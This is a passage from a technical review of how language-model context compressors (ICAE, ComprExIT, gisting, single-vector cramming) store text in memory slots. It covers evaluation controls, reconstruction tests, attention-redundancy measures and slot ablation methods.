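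The ICAE rows come from *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3.2-3B. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model gets more than two thirds of the full-text score with no text. SQuAD, which asks about details of a Wikipedia passage, is a much better test of whether the slots carry the text. But ICAE was trained on these datasets, unlike the model in the no-text column. Even with the full SQuAD passage, that model scored 55.1, less than ICAE with its slots. A fairer control would be a model fine-tuned on the questions and answers without the passages.

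The last row is from *AdaMem* (Sakhno, Davydenko and colleagues, 2026). xRAG, which turns a passage's search vector into a single slot, did far worse than no slots. Sakhno and colleagues explain that xRAG's developers designed it for one document, not 25.

Hiding the text does not guarantee that a model will learn to use the slots. In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of Gemma 2 2B with gist tokens and another without the text. On two of their six datasets, the gist model did little better than the version without the text, even with as many gist tokens as text tokens. Averaging the model's activations over neighbouring tokens had roughly half the error rate of gisting on three datasets, so the gist model's failures were not due to a lack of space.

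A control without slots is especially important when very few slots seem to suffice. In *FlexComp*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ICAE with different numbers of slots for each 510 tokens. Average F1 on six question-answering datasets was 44.7 with 34 slots and 36.9 with one. Measuring how much that one slot contributes to the 36.9 would require training the same model with no slots and comparing the scores.

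Using slots from another text is in one respect a stricter control than using no slots, because it keeps the number of slots and their usual format. But the swapped slots may mislead the decoder and push the score below the no-slot level, so both controls are worth reporting. As in other swap tests, the experimenter should count how often the output matches the other text. In a reconstruction test, the decoder should reproduce the other text almost entirely.

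### Reconstructing the text from the slots

A model can answer questions well from slots that don't preserve the exact wording. In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 8B decoder to recover the text from gist tokens. It reproduced 77.3% of tokens correctly at 4× compression, 39.9% at 8×, 19.3% at 16× and 10.0% at 32×. On questions with retrieved passages, the model using gist tokens at 4× scored 60.6, close to the 61.8 it scored with full attention. On synthetic tasks that require exact recall, it scored 40.6 with gist tokens and 93.9 with full attention.

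These figures depend on the decoder's size. A decoder with a single transformer block recovered only 53.9% of tokens at 4× compression. A reconstruction score, like a probe's score, is therefore a lower bound on what the slots contain.

Ye and colleagues trained a new 158-million-parameter decoder from scratch on frozen slots. Its average loss per token was 4.29 for ICAE and 0.64 for their own method, ComprExIT. They compare these losses with 11.76, the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a small language model with no slots would also do much better than a uniform guess. ICAE's 4.29 might be little better than such a model's loss. But ICAE's own decoder answers many questions from the same kind of slots, so the information is present in a form that the new decoder did not learn to use.

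### 1,568 tokens in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found that a single input vector can make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a text of 1,568 tokens. They optimized a separate vector for each text, rather than having a model produce it by reading the text. They placed a random vector before the text and adjusted it by gradient descent to make each next token more probable, while keeping the model's weights frozen. This took up to 5,000 steps per text, which could last 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models.

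To meet the threshold, the model had to predict 99% of tokens correctly, given the true preceding tokens at each step. The model can predict some tokens without the vector, and for text from books the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens. With random words, which are hard to predict from context, the longest sequence that met the threshold was 792 tokens.

Both lengths are well below the roughly 3,900 tokens that a vector of this size could encode in principle. Kuratov and colleagues found that whether a text fits depends more on how unpredictable it is than on how long it is. The total reduction in the model's uncertainty was only about 7% smaller for random words than for books.

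This result shows how much a vector can hold, but not how much a trained compressor puts in a slot. One optimised vector held 792 tokens of random words, while ICAE's 128 slots could not hold 512 random tokens. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that ICAE was limited by what its encoder had learned, not by the size of its slots.

### Where the slots look

None of these tests shows what each slot holds. The information could be spread across all 128 slots or concentrated in a few. Ye and colleagues looked for redundancy by comparing the slots' attention patterns on 1,000 SQuAD samples. For ICAE, they took the attention from each slot to each text token in the encoder's last layer and averaged it over the attention heads. This gives a matrix A with one row per slot and one column per text token.

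Their first measure is the Pearson correlation between pairs of rows. It is 1 when two slots distribute their attention over the text in the same way. The second is the effective rank, which estimates how many distinct patterns the matrix contains. If A has singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, and each pᵢ is σᵢ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four slots with singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 have an effective rank of 4. With values 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, the shares are 0.77, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077, and the effective rank is about 2.2. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

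ICAE's attention patterns were highly correlated, and its singular values fell steeply. ComprExIT's patterns were less correlated and had a higher effective rank. ComprExIT combines the text's hidden states from all layers of a frozen model and distributes them among the slots with a transport plan instead of attention. The plan sets how much each text token contributes to each slot.

Ye and colleagues conclude that many of ICAE's slots capture redundant content, but the comparison is uneven. The transport plan gives every slot the same total and bases each slot on its own stretch of text, so it favours different patterns by design. ICAE also has a fixed set of 128 slots for SQuAD passages that average 137 tokens, and with nearly one slot per token, the slots had little need to avoid overlap.

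Attention patterns can also be highly correlated because every slot attends to the same few tokens. Suppose two slots each put 90% of their attention on the first of 100 tokens and the other 10% on a second token that differs between the slots. The correlation between their attention patterns is 0.99. If the first token carries no information about the text, all the useful information the two slots collect is different.

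A more fundamental problem is that an attention pattern shows which text a slot attends to but not what information it stores. Two slots can attend to the same sentence and extract different details, such as a name and a date, or attend to different sentences and extract the same fact. The analysis also covers only the last layer, although ICAE's slots collect information at every layer.

Ye and colleagues' ablations are better evidence about what limits compression. With Llama-3.2-1B, replacing ComprExIT's coordinated allocation with attention over local windows lowered average F1 from 66.6 to 61.9. Restricting ComprExIT to the last layer's hidden states lowered F1 to 49.4, so access to earlier layers mattered more than coordinating how the text was divided among the slots.

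### How similar the slots are

*Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the text among the slots. The method splits the text into as many chunks as there are slots and changes the attention mask so that each memory token can attend only to its own chunk and to earlier memory tokens. The paper was published in February 2026, the same month as the first version of Ye and colleagues' paper.

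They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of memory tokens for the same text. In PCC, an earlier compressor without the new mask, most cosines were between 0 and 0.2, but some pairs were very similar and others had negative cosines. With the mask, the distribution was roughly normal. Liu and colleagues interpret PCC's high cosines as redundancy, its low ones as possible noise and its negative ones as possible conflict in meaning. But they also describe their own tokens as more orthogonal and count this as an advantage, which is inconsistent because a cosine near 0 can't be a sign of both noise and rich information.

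Slots can have low similarity without holding useful content. If 128 slots in 4,096 dimensions were filled with random numbers, their cosines would be near zero and their effective rank would be about 127. Slots can also have high similarity without being redundant, because a shared mean can raise their cosines even when the slots differ in other ways.

Different vectors can also hold the same text. Kuratov and colleagues optimised several vectors for each 64-token passage, starting from different random values. All of them reproduced the passage perfectly, but the cosine similarities between vectors for the same passage were almost never above 0.8 and overlapped substantially with those between vectors for different passages.

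Liu and colleagues' stronger evidence is that changing only the mask raised average F1 on four question-answering datasets from 48.8 to 52.0 at 16× compression. But the new mask does not strictly confine a slot's content to its chunk. Text tokens can still attend to all earlier text, so a chunk's hidden states may carry information from previous chunks into the slot.

### Finding out which slot holds what

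To locate the information, an experimenter has to remove slots and see what the decoder can no longer do. *VisCo* (2026), which compresses images, does this by dropping ranges of memory tokens. With text, an experimenter could remove one slot at a time and record which sentences the decoder fails to reconstruct.

With most compressors, this test requires encoding the text only once. *No Mean Feat* (2025) notes that when each slot can attend only to earlier ones, the first ten slots are the same however many follow. The experimenter can therefore use the same encoding to measure performance with the first slot, the first two and so on. Each gain measures only what a slot adds to those before it, not everything it holds. The decoder also needs training with varying numbers of slots, or it may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

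Removing one slot at a time has little effect when the slots hold copies of the same information, as they seemed to in the arithmetic model. If a fact is divided between two slots, removing either one destroys it, even though neither slot contains it alone. Keeping only one slot at a time distinguishes these cases, because the decoder can recover a fact from a single slot if it was copied but not if it was divided.

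A slot may also decode to different text depending on its neighbours. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) compresses text into codes from a learned vocabulary. The same code produced different text in different contexts, and one sentence could have several valid sequences of codes. Where this happens, an experimenter has to test a slot with several sets of neighbours before assigning it any fixed content.
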